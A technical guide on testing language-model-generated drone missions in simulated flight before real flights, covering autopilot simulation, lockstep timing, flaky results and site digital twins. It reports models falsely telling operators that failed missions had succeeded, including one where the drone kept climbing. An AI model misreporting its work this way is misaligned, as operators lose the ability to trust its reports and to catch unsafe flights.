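# Testing language-model-generated drone missions in simulation before flight

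## What a language-model drone mission is and why it is rehearsed

In a language-model drone mission, a person (the operator) asks for a flight in ordinary words, and a large language model turns the request into instructions a drone can carry out. These instructions form the mission plan, which may be a list of points to visit, a short program or a sequence of single commands. Flight software on the drone, called the autopilot, keeps the aircraft stable and carries out the plan without anyone steering by hand.

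Drones flew pre-planned missions long before language models existed. Usually, a person on the ground clicks points on a map, uploads the plan and lets the drone fly it. PX4's *Missions* describes this process for one widely used open-source autopilot. The person has at least looked at every point before take-off, which an operator who types a sentence has not done. Rehearsing the plan with a simulated drone gives that operator a chance to see where the drone will go before the real flight.

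A language model is a poor choice for a job that never changes. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) compared eleven models with a fixed script that used the same flight commands. The script passed all eight missions it ran on ArduPilot, the other main open-source autopilot. It was faster than the models, and its timing was exact. A model was useful when nobody could write the steps in advance. In one mission, the model had to find the nearest hospital through a map service, fly there and return, and 37 of 51 trials succeeded.

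### The water-tower example

The example from here on is this request: "Photograph the water tower from 15 m away at three heights, then come back." All figures are invented. The tower stands 1,500 m from the pad. The drone cruises at 10 m/s and draws 250 W. Its battery holds 70 Wh, of which 20 Wh should remain in reserve at landing. The drone hovers for 60 seconds in total and must never come within 10 m of the tower.

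By a simple estimate, the drone can do the job easily. The trip out and back takes 300 seconds and the hovering another 60, so the drone flies for six minutes, or a tenth of an hour. At 250 W that uses 25 Wh, half of the 50 Wh available above the reserve. This estimate assumes still air and equal power for hovering and cruising, and it leaves out the climb.

But the request doesn't give the tower's coordinates, any heights or the side to photograph from, and "15 m away" could mean from the wall or from the centre. The model has to fill in each of these details from other information or guess.

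### From the request to the motors

The oldest form of mission plan is the waypoint list. Drones and ground software exchange these lists in a common message format, MAVLink. According to MAVLink's *Mission (Plan) Protocol*, each entry holds a command number, up to seven parameters and a field for the coordinate frame, the reference from which position and height are measured. Some entries move the drone, some trigger an action such as taking a picture, and some make it wait. A list for the tower might have the drone take off, fly to a point 15 m from the tower at the lowest of three heights, aim the camera, hover, take the picture, repeat this at the other two heights, return and land. To upload the list, the ground software sends the number of entries, and the drone requests them one at a time, then sends an acknowledgement. The drone should keep the old plan until it has accepted all of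 the new one.

A program can do things that a plain list cannot, such as stopping a search once the camera has detected a person. In *AeroGen* (Astu and Simmhan, 2026), models turned requests of 70 to 102 words into Python programs of 70 to 407 lines. One request told the drone to visit three delivery points, descend to 1 m and hover for ten seconds at each, and abandon the deliveries and return if it was going to run out of battery. Free-form code takes time to write. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes TypeFly, a system that cuts this time to under half a second by restricting the model to a tiny drone language with words such as "takeoff", "move" and "rotate".

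With live tool calls, the model receives a list of functions, requests one (such as "take off"), reads the result and then requests the next, so no finished plan exists at take-off. Ramos Silva and Burke's server offers 98 such functions to any model that can call them. The method also works on cheap hardware. In *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions*, Gorpynich (2026) connected Anthropic's model Claude to a small consumer drone that accepts text commands such as "forward 50". Gorpynich's code never resends a movement command, because the drone might then make the same move twice.

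The value of a rehearsal depends on the mission's form. An operator can rehearse a waypoint list or a program and then fly the same one, although a program may branch differently in the air. The model generates live calls during the flight, so rehearsing them only samples how it tends to behave. Ramos Silva and Burke repeated 17 simulated PX4 trials that had passed, and 14 passed again.

Ground software carries the plan or commands from the model to the drone. Often it only passes them along, but it can also reject them. Ramos Silva and Burke's server checks every command against height and speed limits and a geofence, a boundary the drone may not cross, and rejects any command that violates them.

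The autopilot then works out how to fly each leg. In PX4, an estimator uses sensor readings to estimate the drone's position and tilt. Controllers compare the estimate with the planned position and compute the tilt and thrust needed to correct the difference. A mixer turns those into commands for the individual motors. The autopilot also has failsafes, which are automatic responses to trouble, such as returning home when the battery is low. None of these components represents the purpose of the trip, so the autopilot won't detect that a waypoint is in the wrong field and will fly there as planned.

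### How fast each part acts

| Part | What it settles | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The purpose of the flight and its limits | Before the flight, or by stepping in during it |
| Language model writing a program | Route, order, heights, use of the camera | Under 200 s for a whole program (Astu and Simmhan) |
| Language model making live calls | The next command | 0.6 to 3.1 s per turn at the median, with no upper limit (Ramos Silva and Burke) |
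| Checks in the ground server | Whether a command goes through | 0.12 ms at the median (Ramos Silva and Burke) |
| Autopilot control loops | Tilt, thrust and motor speed | Hundreds of times a second (Ramos Silva and Burke) |
| Motion sensors | Nothing; they supply the readings | Typically 1,000 samples a second, published 250 times a second (PX4) |

These speeds limit what the model can safely control. At 10 m/s, the drone covers 6 m during a 0.6-second model turn and 31 m during a 3.1-second one. It takes photos 15 m from the tower, only 5 m outside the 10 m limit. If the model steered it towards the tower with live calls at cruising speed, the drone could therefore break the limit between one command and the next.

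Models also have no clock. A model can let time pass only by making another call, so the length of a hover depends on how many calls it makes and how long each one takes. Ramos Silva and Burke asked for a hover of about ten seconds in 110 trials. The hovers lasted from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds, and only 26 were within two seconds of the target. They conclude that anything with a deadline belongs in ordinary code beneath the model. For the tower, the model can reasonably choose the photo points, but the hover times and the 10 m limit need software with predictable timing.

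Unlike live calls, an uploaded plan can also keep running after the connection drops. In one of Ramos Silva and Burke's tests, the server held the whole mission, and a 37.8-minute simulated flight finished even though the script that started it was absent for four minutes. That flight did not involve a language model. When models supervised a long survey, three of nine trials passed.

### How a plan that reads well can still be wrong

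Suppose the model places the three photo points 120 degrees apart around the tower, each 15 m from its centre line. Each waypoint is correct, but according to PX4's *Mission Mode (Multicopter)*, the autopilot flies straight from one waypoint to the next and plans no other path. The line between two of these points passes 15 × cos 60° = 7.5 m from the tower's centre, well inside the limit, and the tower's width reduces the clearance further. An operator reading the list would see three sensible positions, but the list does not include the legs between them, where the fault lies.

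A plan can also set the wrong height. A waypoint's altitude is measured from the take-off point in one coordinate frame and from sea level in another, and one field in the entry sets which frame applies. If the take-off point is 200 m above sea level, an altitude of 30 m is reasonable for a photograph in the first frame but is 170 m below the take-off point in the second. The plan could also omit the entry that aims the camera, in which case the drone would fly the correct route but photograph the wrong thing.

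The autopilot's own checks catch few such mistakes. PX4 runs what its developers call basic sanity checks when a plan arrives and again before it starts. Among the most important are whether any item conflicts with a geofence and whether a required take-off or landing item is missing. By default, the settings for multicopters require neither item. If the first waypoint is suspiciously far from home, PX4 warns the user but still allows the mission to start. An accepted upload therefore shows that the plan is well formed and breaks none of the stored rules. The checks don't account for the tower unless someone has stored a geofence around it.

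A more capable model can only partly solve the problem, because many of these errors come from missing information. Astu and Simmhan first asked Claude Opus 4.8, which they class as a frontier model, to write drone programs without their structured guidance. It succeeded on 35% of navigation tasks and on none of the missions that combined flying with cameras and image analysis. They then tested which information mattered for those harder missions. With programming rules, descriptions of the drone's functions and worked examples, 8% of runs succeeded. When the prompt also described the particular drone, the available computing resources and the site, all 25 runs succeeded. Removing only the site description made the delivery mission fail, because the programs could not reliably route around obstacles they had no information about.

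That perfect score rests on five runs for each of five missions, and Astu and Simmhan do not present it as a guarantee. It also depends on the site description being accurate. If a crane went up after the description was written, it would be missing from the prompt, and the program would read just as well. Inspecting the program is not enough to establish that it will work. In *AeroEval*, Astu, Rabha and Simmhan (2026) checked the text of generated programs and then tested them in simulated flight. About two in three of the programs that passed the text checks failed in simulation.

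### Finding out in simulation

Learning what a plan does requires flying it, and a simulated drone is cheaper to fly than a real one. As ArduPilot's *Simulation* puts it, "Crashing simulated planes is a lot cheaper than crashing real ones!" Ramos Silva and Burke ran most of their scored trials in simulation, with 1,010 there and 27 on real aircraft. The real flights took place inside netted cages, no higher than 3 m and no faster than 2 m/s, while a safety pilot stood by with a switch that could cut the motors. In the *AeroEval* tests, a full run of writing, checking, simulating and rewriting took from about two minutes to 2.4 hours depending on the mission, and the model fees were about three US cents per rewrite with a small model.

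A rehearsal means flying a candidate, a version of the plan that nobody has yet accepted, in simulation before a real aircraft flies it. The main software is the real autopilot and a physics simulator, such as Gazebo or AirSim, which computes how the drone moves and what its sensors would read. The simulator sends sensor readings to the autopilot, the autopilot returns motor commands, the simulator moves the drone accordingly, and the cycle repeats. PX4's *Simulation* explains that the two run in lockstep, which allows them to go faster than real time. At ten times normal speed, if the computer can keep up, the six-minute tower flight would take 36 seconds.

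Software-in-the-loop (SITL) simulation runs the autopilot on an ordinary computer. ArduPilot's *SITL Simulator (Software in the Loop)* explains that this is the same code that flies the aircraft, compiled for a PC instead of a flight controller. Hardware-in-the-loop (HITL) simulation runs the autopilot on its real flight computer, while a simulator supplies the sensor data and the motors stay off. PX4's developers recommend simulation mainly for trying out changes to the autopilot's code. A rehearsal instead tests the plan and leaves the code unchanged.

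The simulated world has to contain the tower, at the right height and in the right place. The route that passes 7.5 m from the tower's centre would finish without incident if the simulation contained only an empty plain. A digital twin is a simulated copy of a particular site or aircraft, built from measurements of the real one.

A test also needs a rule or judge, called a test oracle, to decide whether the flight passed. For the tower, the oracle might require three pictures from 15 m, a closest approach of more than 10 m and a landing on the pad with at least 20 Wh left. The model's own report is too unreliable to serve as the oracle. In 62 of the 124 failed trials in Ramos Silva and Burke's tests, the operator received a report from the model that the mission had succeeded. Some of those reports had an innocent cause, such as a function that returned "success" when the drone accepted a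 command but before it moved, but an operator could not have told the difference from the report.

The simulated flight can still differ from the real one. *PX4 Simulator Community Survey* (2025) describes real-world tests that invalidate simulation results as "the biggest problem of all". Dronecode, the foundation behind PX4, wrote this when announcing the survey, before any drone developers had answered, but the admission carries weight because Dronecode has every reason to promote simulation. The difference matters for the tower job because the operator probably can't see a small drone at 1,500 m and would like to do something else for six minutes. A flight is unattended if no one watches it closely enough to intervene in time. After the simulated drone photographs the tower and lands safely, the operator still needs to know what that shows about the real flight and whether it is enough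 to stop watching.

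## Choosing and setting up the simulated autopilot

How much a simulated flight can show about a real one depends first on how much of the aircraft's own software it runs. A SITL simulation runs nearly all of that software.

### One time step

A simulated flight advances in small steps of time. Suppose each step lasts 4 milliseconds and the drone is cruising towards the water tower at 10 m/s. One step then goes like this:

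1. The physics simulator takes the thrust of each motor, adds gravity and drag, and computes the drone's new position, speed and tilt. The drone has moved 4 cm.
2. The simulator computes what the sensors would read there: acceleration, rotation, air pressure, magnetic field and, less often, a satellite position.
3. The autopilot's estimator uses these readings to update its position and tilt.
4. The controllers compute new motor commands from the updated estimate.
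5. The commands go back to the simulator, and the next step begins.

At this rate, the six-minute tower flight takes 90,000 steps. The estimator, the controllers, the failsafes and the mission logic that picks the next waypoint are all real flight code. The simulator replaces the sensors, motors, propellers, battery and air. SITL also replaces the flight computer and its operating system with a PC and the PC's operating system.

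The autopilot navigates by an estimate of the drone's position, but the simulator records the exact position. PX4's standard simulator interface has a separate message for this true state, which developers can log and compare with the estimate. If the estimate were 2 m off, the autopilot's record could show the drone passing 11 m from the tower when it had passed at 9 m. The operator should therefore use the simulator's record to measure clearance.

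A simulator can also fly a drone without running a real autopilot, which is simpler but leaves out behaviour that matters. *Layered Outer-Loop Control for Disturbance-Robust Multi-Waypoint UAV Arrival* (2026) tests a controller for reaching and holding waypoints, first in PyBullet, a lightweight physics simulator, and then with PX4 and Gazebo. With PX4, every command passed through the flight software before it affected the drone. Settling at a waypoint became sensitive to delay, and the way the drone arrived had more influence on how well it held position. These effects matter for the tower mission because the drone must hover steadily straight after a fast leg.

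### On a PC or on the flight computer

A PC is usually much faster than a flight computer, so a program that runs fast enough in SITL may run too slowly on the flight computer. Two methods include the real flight computer in the simulation. In HITL simulation, a PC computes the physics and connects to the flight computer by cable. In PX4's simulation-in-hardware (SIH), the flight computer computes the physics too, so it needs no PC to simulate the flight. SIH can also run on an ordinary PC as a small built-in simulator for SITL.

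According to PX4's *Hardware Simulation*, running the autopilot on the flight computer tests more of the flight code than SITL does and can reveal problems that would not appear on a desktop computer, or even on a different flight controller board. The sensor drivers, the programs that read the physical sensors, are still not used. According to *px4 sih*, a guide from the flight computer maker ModalAI, the rest of the flight software runs exactly as it does in real flight.

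| Fault | SITL | HITL | SIH on the flight computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong route, height or order of steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unsuitable autopilot setting | Yes, if the run uses the aircraft's settings | Yes, same condition | Yes, same condition |
| Flight computer too slow or short of memory | No | Yes | Yes, though the physics adds a load of its own |
| Fault in a sensor driver | No | No | No |
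| Bad wiring to a sensor or motor | No | No | No |
| Vibration, a damaged propeller or a worn motor | No | No | No |

Simulation can partly test the wiring between the flight computer and other equipment. If the drone carries a second computer for image analysis, the operator can connect that actual computer to a simulated aircraft and test the link and the computer's program together.

The hardware methods have weaker support than SITL. PX4's *Hardware in the Loop Simulation (HITL)* warns that volunteers maintain HITL and that it "may or may not work with current versions of PX4". HITL also relies on jMAVSim or Gazebo Classic, an older simulator that the core team no longer maintains. SIH on the flight computer depends on volunteers as well. Project AirSim's *Using a PX4 Controller as Hardware-In-The-Loop (HITL)* lists one supported airframe, the quadcopter, and two boards that its developers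 have tested.

Most of the faults that differ between a language model's candidate missions are in the first row of the table, and SITL can show every fault in that row. It is reasonable to fly every candidate in SITL and to use the flight computer when its firmware, settings or onboard programs change. A bench test and a short supervised flight have to cover the faults in the last three rows.

### Choosing a simulator

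Researchers have so many simulators to choose from that finding the right one is a significant challenge, according to *Survey of Simulators for Aerial Robots* (Dimmig, Silano and colleagues, 2023). When Dronecode announced its 2025 survey, it described the available tools as fragmented and listed difficult installation and limited performance among developers' problems. Kimberly McGuire wrote up the survey in December with answers from 120 people, and PX4's developers now refer users to her report for an analysis of needs and complaints.

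PX4 users mainly choose between Gazebo, which is a full 3D simulator, and SIH, which has no graphics. IAMAI Simulations' *Project AirSim* is a third option for missions that need realistic images.

| | Gazebo | SIH on a PC | Project AirSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Motion, GNSS, pressure, compass, camera, depth camera, lidar | Motion, GNSS, pressure, compass, airspeed, distance, optical flow; no camera | Include camera, lidar and radar |
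| Scenery | Any world the user builds; an empty plane by default | Flat ground, or a terrain map in the newest version | Photorealistic worlds in Unreal Engine, a game engine |
| Speed | About 6–10 times real time on a powerful desktop, 3–4 on a laptop | The fastest option for PX4, according to its developers | Depends on the graphics, which the user can turn off |
| Upkeep | PX4's core team supports its use | PX4's core team; only the quadcopter is stable | IAMAI Simulations and volunteers |

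ArduPilot's SITL comes with its own physics models, so it too can fly a mission without a separate simulator.

The tower mission could use two of these simulators in turn. Checking the route requires no scenery, because a short script can compute the distance from the flown track to the tower's known position. SIH or ArduPilot's built-in physics would be enough to catch the leg that passes 7.5 m from the tower's centre. However, the operator needs Gazebo or Project AirSim, and a model of the tower, to check whether the camera points at the tower.

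Screening candidates in a simple simulator also saves time. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) describes a tool for finding obstacle layouts that bring a PX4 drone dangerously close to a collision. Because one full test could take several minutes, the tool first estimated each flight path in a rough simulator that was about ten times faster, then ran only the promising layouts in full. A mission rehearsal can use the same order to reject bad plans early, but any plan that passes the rough simulator still needs a full simulation.

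#### What happened to AirSim

Many papers on language models and drones use AirSim, so a newcomer may well start there. However, Microsoft has archived it, according to Microsoft Research's *Aerial Informatics and Robotics Platform*. The code remains available but will get no further updates. After Microsoft discontinued work on the intended successor, Project AirSim, former AirSim engineers at IAMAI Simulations took it over. Project AirSim runs on Windows 11 and Ubuntu 22, and version 0.2.0, released in June 2026, added support for Unreal Engine 5.7. Its team is small, with nine contributors listed in ROS Aerial's *Simulation of Aerial Robotics*, a community list of simulators.

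Colosseum, from Codex Laboratories, is another descendant of AirSim. One of the copies other developers made of it, OpenSourceVideoGames' *AirSim*, closed in April 2026 with a note directing users to Project AirSim. The closure affects only that copy, but anyone starting now has more reason to choose Project AirSim than Colosseum.

Researchers have continued to use the original regardless. Feng, Snoussi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models to Enhance Multi-task Drone Operations in Simulated Environments*, used it to run drone commands written by a small language model. They chose it because they consider PX4 with Gazebo "comparatively rudimentary" at reproducing real scenes. Their argument is strongest for missions that depend on camera images. Better graphics do little to show whether a waypoint is in the right place, and they do not make the autopilot any more realistic. Project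 AirSim, for example, offers both its own simple flight controller and a connection to PX4. A mission flown with the simple controller would look convincing but would not test any of the software on a PX4 aircraft.

Gazebo's naming is also confusing. Gazebo Classic was originally called Gazebo, a name that now refers to the program formerly called Gazebo Ignition. An old tutorial, or a language model trained on one, may give instructions for the wrong program.

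### Setting up a run

**Firmware.** The simulated autopilot should run the same firmware version as the aircraft. *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of a learned flight controller, gives a good rule, which is to use one PX4 release for every run and record it with the results. Even with matching versions, the simulated and real autopilots can still behave differently. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) tested six failures from simulation on a real six-rotor drone running the same PX4 version. Four recurred. The other two involved geofence and failsafe handling, which suggested that the simulated geofence did not closely match the real one.

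The plan should reach the simulated drone through the same ground software that will send it to the aircraft. In Ramos Silva and Burke's PX4 trials, 13 failures came from a defect in their own server, which accepted a plan and reported that the mission had started, but the drone did not fly it. The model's plan was correct in 11 of the 13. An operator who loaded those plans into the simulator by hand would have missed the defect.

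**Aircraft type.** ArduPilot's *Using SITL* explains that the frame type selects both the starting parameters and the physics model. If the user does not choose one, ArduPilot's copter simulation flies a quadcopter, even if the real aircraft has six rotors. In SIH, the physics model and the controllers use separate groups of parameters to represent the aircraft, and the user has to make the two groups agree.

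**Parameters.** An autopilot has many adjustable settings, called parameters, including speed limits and failsafe responses. The run should load the parameter file saved from the actual aircraft, but some values have to differ. According to PX4's *SIH Simulation*, simulated satellite readings arrive instantly, so its developers set the expected delay to zero, which would normally be unrealistic on a real drone. Calibration values also differ, because they correct for flaws in particular sensors that the simulated ones do not have. The operator should list every difference to judge the result fairly and to keep simulation-only values off the aircraft.

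**Home position.** The simulated drone has to start at the real pad's latitude, longitude and height, which ArduPilot measures from sea level. If a plan contains the frame error described earlier, its photo points are far below the real pad. But if the simulated pad is wrongly set at sea level, the drone climbs to 30 m and takes its photographs, and the dangerous plan passes the test.

**Clean reset.** Parameters and scenery left over from one simulation run can affect the next. ArduPilot's SITL saves changed parameters in `eeprom.bin` and loads them at the next start, so a failsafe that someone switched off for one test stays off. Deleting the file or starting with the `-w` option restores the defaults. In Gazebo, the setting that selects a world has no effect if a simulation is already running, according to PX4's *Gazebo Simulation*. An operator could request a world with a tower, get the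 empty one still running from an earlier test, and record a flight with no collisions. PX4's *SIH on Flight Controller Hardware* recommends resetting all parameters before setting up SIH on a flight computer.

ArduPilot can give each run its own directory, with the flight log, the parameters and any waypoints the ground software downloaded. To repeat a run, the operator also needs the firmware and simulator versions, the world file, the starting position and the speed setting. Project AirSim's 2026 release lets a script read the exact build from the running simulator, which is more reliable than typing in a version number by hand.

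These records matter most when something changes during a series of tests. Ramos Silva and Burke fixed a server defect and repeated 49 failed PX4 trials. Of these, 22 passed, 20 failed again and 7 produced no valid repeat. The new flights ran on a different simulator installation with later server code, and the models could behave differently each time, so the 22 passes do not measure the effect of the fix alone.

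### Lockstep and simulation speed

In lockstep, the simulator and autopilot wait for each other at every step. The autopilot takes its time from the simulator instead of the computer's clock, so a slow computer makes the flight take longer without making the sensor readings late. A developer can pause the flight, inspect it and continue. To run faster than real time, the user sets a speed factor in PX4, such as 2 for twice normal speed. If the computer cannot keep up, the simulation slows down automatically. At the speeds PX4's developers give for Gazebo, the tower flight takes 36 to 60 seconds on a powerful desktop and 90 to 120 seconds on a laptop.

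When a simulator doesn't support lockstep, the user can turn it off in PX4. PX4 and the simulator then both follow the computer's clock, and neither waits for the other, according to PX4's older user guide. A busy computer could deliver sensor readings late and make the drone wobble for reasons unrelated to the mission. Users can't turn lockstep off with Gazebo.

The language model and any program it writes usually run outside the lockstep. An uploaded waypoint list works at any simulation speed because the autopilot times its hovers in simulated seconds, but a Python program that waits by the computer's clock will hover for the wrong time unless the simulation runs at normal speed. At ten times normal speed, the 60 seconds of hovering at the tower would last 600 simulated seconds. The flight would take 15 minutes and use 62.5 Wh, more than the 50 Wh available above the reserve, so a sound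 plan would fail. At half speed, the hovers would last only 30 simulated seconds in total, and a plan that used too much energy could pass.

Live tool calls have the same problem. At ten times normal speed, the drone would cover 310 m during a 3.1-second model turn. Rehearsals of live calls should therefore run at normal speed, as should any program not written to use simulated time.

### Why the same flight can end differently

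PX4's developers describe SIH as deterministic, meaning the same inputs should produce the same flight. Lockstep makes this possible by fixing the order in which the simulator and autopilot act, but other parts of a larger set-up can still vary. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) lists several sources of variation, including rounding in the physics calculations, the order in which a computer runs parallel tasks, and delays in the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common set of tools for passing messages between robot programs. If a robot steers by camera, a small delay can make it analyse a different image, turn slightly differently and see something else on the next step.

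Software testers call a test flaky if it can pass on one run and fail on another with the same inputs. Valle and colleagues cite a study of simulated self-driving cars by Amini and colleagues, in which between 4% and 68% of the tests, depending on the set-up, had soft flakiness, meaning that the measurements varied between runs. Hard flakiness, meaning that the verdict changed, reached 74% in some set-ups. The study tested cars in traffic, so these figures do not give a rate for drone missions.

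Valle and colleagues wanted to find which part of a test causes an intermittent failure. They used an elevator control program, a wheeled robot in Gazebo and a robot arm controlled by an AI model. Their method first repeats the failed test, groups the failures by type and selects the most common type. It then removes part of the test, runs the shorter version several times and leaves that part out if the same failure still occurs often enough. In their worked example, a robot leaves its track at the 17th of 20 waypoints, and the method reduces the test to waypoints 14 to 17.

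The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because they left out earlier events that had added random variation. This suggests that a drone operator could investigate an occasional failure by starting the simulated drone just before the trouble and repeating that part. But none of the three systems was a drone. The closest, the wheeled robot, steered by camera, which adds variation that a plain waypoint mission doesn't have.

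Drone test results can also vary between runs. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025), a study of obstacle avoidance on PX4, reports that the same simulated test can pass in some runs and fail in others, mostly in borderline cases, and that the drone may take different paths around the same obstacle. In the tower mission, a leg that stays 15 m away has 5 m to spare and would probably pass every time, but one that comes within 10.2 m might not. The closest distance in each run is therefore more useful than a pass or fail result, because it shows how near the mission came to failing.

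A single pass is weak evidence when results vary. If a mission fails in one run out of ten, it still has a 90% chance of passing a single rehearsal. The operator would need 29 passes in a row to bring the chance of missing such a fault below 5%, assuming the runs are independent. On a powerful desktop, 29 tower flights would take about 17 to 29 minutes. A fully deterministic simulator would repeat the same flight 29 times, so the operator would have to vary something, such as the wind or the battery's starting charge.

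Repeated trials also need to separate variation in the simulator from variation in the model. When Ramos Silva and Burke repeated trials that had passed, some failed. The model had issued new commands each time, so either the model or the simulator could have caused the failures. To test the simulator alone, the operator can save one plan and fly the same file repeatedly. Asking the model for a new plan each time tests both together.

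### Letting the model set up the simulator

A language model can do much of this set-up work itself. In a trial at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, Crase, Pywell and Rosser gave models access to a computer's command line through a tool called Open Interpreter (*AI Large Language Models for control of uncrewed aerial systems*, MODSIM 2025, Adelaide). The models installed ArduPilot's SITL and the Python packages they needed, then wrote and ran programs for requests such as climbing to 20 m, flying 100 m north and returning to land. Some requests needed more calculation or context, such as "fly 1km towards Sydney".

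The models generally succeeded, but not always on the first attempt. In one failure, the simulated drone kept climbing while the model reported that the drone had flown north and finished the mission. Crase and colleagues give no success rates, and their leading model was GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. The trial shows that models could do this work in 2025, but not how reliably current models do it.

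Crase and colleagues also point out that switching from the simulated drone to a real one can be as simple as changing the address that receives the commands. They see this as an advantage because the same laptop can test a program and then send it to the aircraft, even during a flight. But one wrong address could send an untested program to a real drone. The rehearsal computer should have no connection to the aircraft until the operator has accepted the plan. That is impossible for rehearsals during a flight, so in those cases software outside the model's control should choose the address.

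A model that both writes the plan and sets up the simulator can make the same mistake in both. If it wrongly places the pad at sea level, it may write the wrong altitude in the plan and enter the wrong home height in the simulator, and the simulation will then reveal neither error. Ramos Silva and Burke, who used AI coding agents to build and run their tests, checked each agent's work against flight records and server logs instead of relying on the agent's own report. For a routine rehearsal, a person can write the set-up script once, check its values against the aircraft and the site, and block the model from changing it.

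## Reproducing the real site in simulation

The operator has to add the site's ground, tower and any other obstacles to the simulator's default world. How well these match the real site limits what a rehearsal can test. The simulated tower can be several metres from its true position even when the scene looks exactly like the site through the simulated camera.

### Three kinds of digital twin

Engineers disagree about what counts as a digital twin, though for a rehearsal the label matters less than what the model contains. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) uses the term only for a replica of a drone that is continuously updated with live data. Russell Bernal, Petterson and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations*, expect data to flow both ways and call a model that only receives data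 a "digital shadow". Other teams use "digital twin" for a copy that never changes after they build it.

| Kind of twin | What it needs | What it can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual twin | Realistic surfaces in roughly the right places | The camera would have the tower in view | The drone stays 10 m from the tower |
| Measured twin | Geometry in real coordinates, with a known error | The drone clears every surveyed object, within that error | The drone clears objects that the survey missed or that arrived later |
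| Live twin | Current reports from the drone or the site | The plan still suits the conditions in those reports | The underlying geometry is accurate |

A digital twin could receive the drone's position ten times a second and still have the tower in the wrong place, because live data does not correct errors in the twin's geometry.

### Building the site

Simulations usually take the shape of the ground from an elevation model, a grid of heights. A terrain model records only the bare earth, while a surface model also includes buildings and vegetation. Russell Bernal and colleagues used a terrain model from the US Geological Survey (USGS). A simulation built from that model alone would be missing trees and structures such as water towers.

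Buildings and trees need different data sources from terrain. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) describes a simulation of a real flight area, built from public data before the flights there. The terrain came from an elevation model and the buildings from a public set of 3D models. For vegetation, software filled the wooded areas found in satellite images with generated trees. The woods are therefore in the right place, but the individual trees are invented. The simulation was good enough for developing a navigation system, but it could not show whether a drone would clear a particular branch.

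The operator can measure the tower itself by laser scanning (lidar), which times reflected pulses of light, or by photogrammetry, which computes 3D positions from overlapping photographs. Both methods produce a cloud of points that software can join into a surface.

The next step is to align that surface with real coordinates. LIDAR Magazine's *Towards Understanding the New Three-Dimensional Accuracy of the ASPRS Accuracy Standards* (2025) describes the usual check. A surveyor measures several recognisable points on the ground, typically to about 2 cm, and compares them with the same points in the model. If the model differs from the survey by 10 cm, including the survey's own 2 cm error gives a combined error of √(10² + 2²) = 10.2 cm. Users of lidar data rarely check its horizontal accuracy, according to the article, but a 15 m stand-off depends mainly on horizontal position.

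The tower also needs a collision shape, because the physics simulator may not treat a visible surface as solid. Without one, the simulated drone could fly through the tower and land safely. A plain cylinder is enough if it is at least as wide as the tower at every height.

No-fly areas are volumes with a boundary on the map and lower and upper height limits. The operator should load the same volumes into both the simulator and the autopilot's geofence.

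Finally, the language model needs a matching text description. For the tower, it might give the centre's coordinates, a radius of 5 m, a top 35 m above the pad, the 10 m limit, the survey date and the likely position error. Coordinates need enough decimal places, because rounding a latitude to four places can move the tower by up to 5.6 m.

### How accurate public maps are

Map publishers often state accuracy as a root-mean-square error (RMSE), a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors. The US lidar figures below are requirements in USGS's *Lidar Base Specification* (2025). The European Environment Agency (EEA) publishes the figures for Copernicus, a worldwide surface model. *VoxCity* (2025), a system that builds 3D city models from open data, lists figures for two sources of building heights. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses codes to grade the accuracy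 of its obstacle records.

| Map source | Published accuracy | Main limit for the tower flight | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lidar, quality level 2 | 0.10 m RMSE in height on open ground; at least 2 pulses per square metre | The bare-earth grid omits the tower | USGS |
| Copernicus 30 m model | Under 4 m in height and 6 m horizontally, at 90% confidence | The tower fills only part of one grid cell; data from 2010–2015 | EEA |
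| OpenStreetMap building data | No accuracy figure; 24% complete in city centres | The tower or its height may be missing | *VoxCity* |
| UT-GLOBUS building heights | 7.8 m RMSE | Heights are predictions | *VoxCity* |
| FAA obstacle records, best code | 6 m horizontally, 1 m in height | Many records have worse codes or unknown accuracy | FAA |

The table omits Google's Photorealistic 3D Tiles, which many drone simulators use for scenery, because Google publishes no accuracy figure. In Radin's *Cesium ION Accuracy Information Request*, a user asked for one on the forum of Cesium, whose software streams the tiles, and was told that Google does not release capture dates either. Google Maps Platform's *Commonly asked questions about our recently launched Photorealistic 3D Tiles* describes the tiles as a visualisation product that is not "survey-grade". Parked cars can merge with the surface,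 and treetops can float. The same page prohibits programs from reading and recording measurements from the tiles, so anyone planning to extract collision shapes from them should check the current terms.

These tiles suit a visual twin, but a camera test has to wait for the scenery to load. *AirZoo* (2026), which used AirSim to collect aerial images over Google's tiles, waited at each position for the tiles to load before recording.

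Accurate data can also be old. USGS's *Validation of the Geometric Accuracy of Airborne Light Detection and Ranging Data* (2025) confirmed that a lidar survey of eastern Iowa met the quality level 2 requirements, but the aircraft had collected the data in 2019, so a tower built in 2020 would be missing. A recent release may also contain old data. Overture, a worldwide building map, had a new release in February 2026, but *Global Building Area Estimation Products* (2026) explains that Overture merges existing datasets, so its coverage depends on theirs.

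### What a 1 m error does to the tower flight

The real tower might stand 1 m from its mapped position. The plan puts each photo point 15 m from the mapped centre, with all distances measured from the tower's centre line. If the tower is 1 m closer to the drone than mapped, the real distance is 14 m, and if it is 1 m further away, 16 m. A sideways error hardly changes the distance (√(15² + 1²) = 15.03 m), but it puts the tower 3.8 degrees off the centre of the picture. At the photo points, the drone is still at least 4 m beyond its 10 m minimum distance.

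The legs between those points have less margin because they pass closer to the tower. Suppose the model corrects its earlier plan by placing neighbouring photo points 90 degrees apart instead of 120. The straight leg between them now passes 15 × cos 45° = 10.6 m from the mapped centre, so the plan passes the rehearsal. But if the real tower is 1 m closer to that leg than mapped, the drone passes it at 9.6 m and breaks the limit, which makes the rehearsal's pass a false acceptance.

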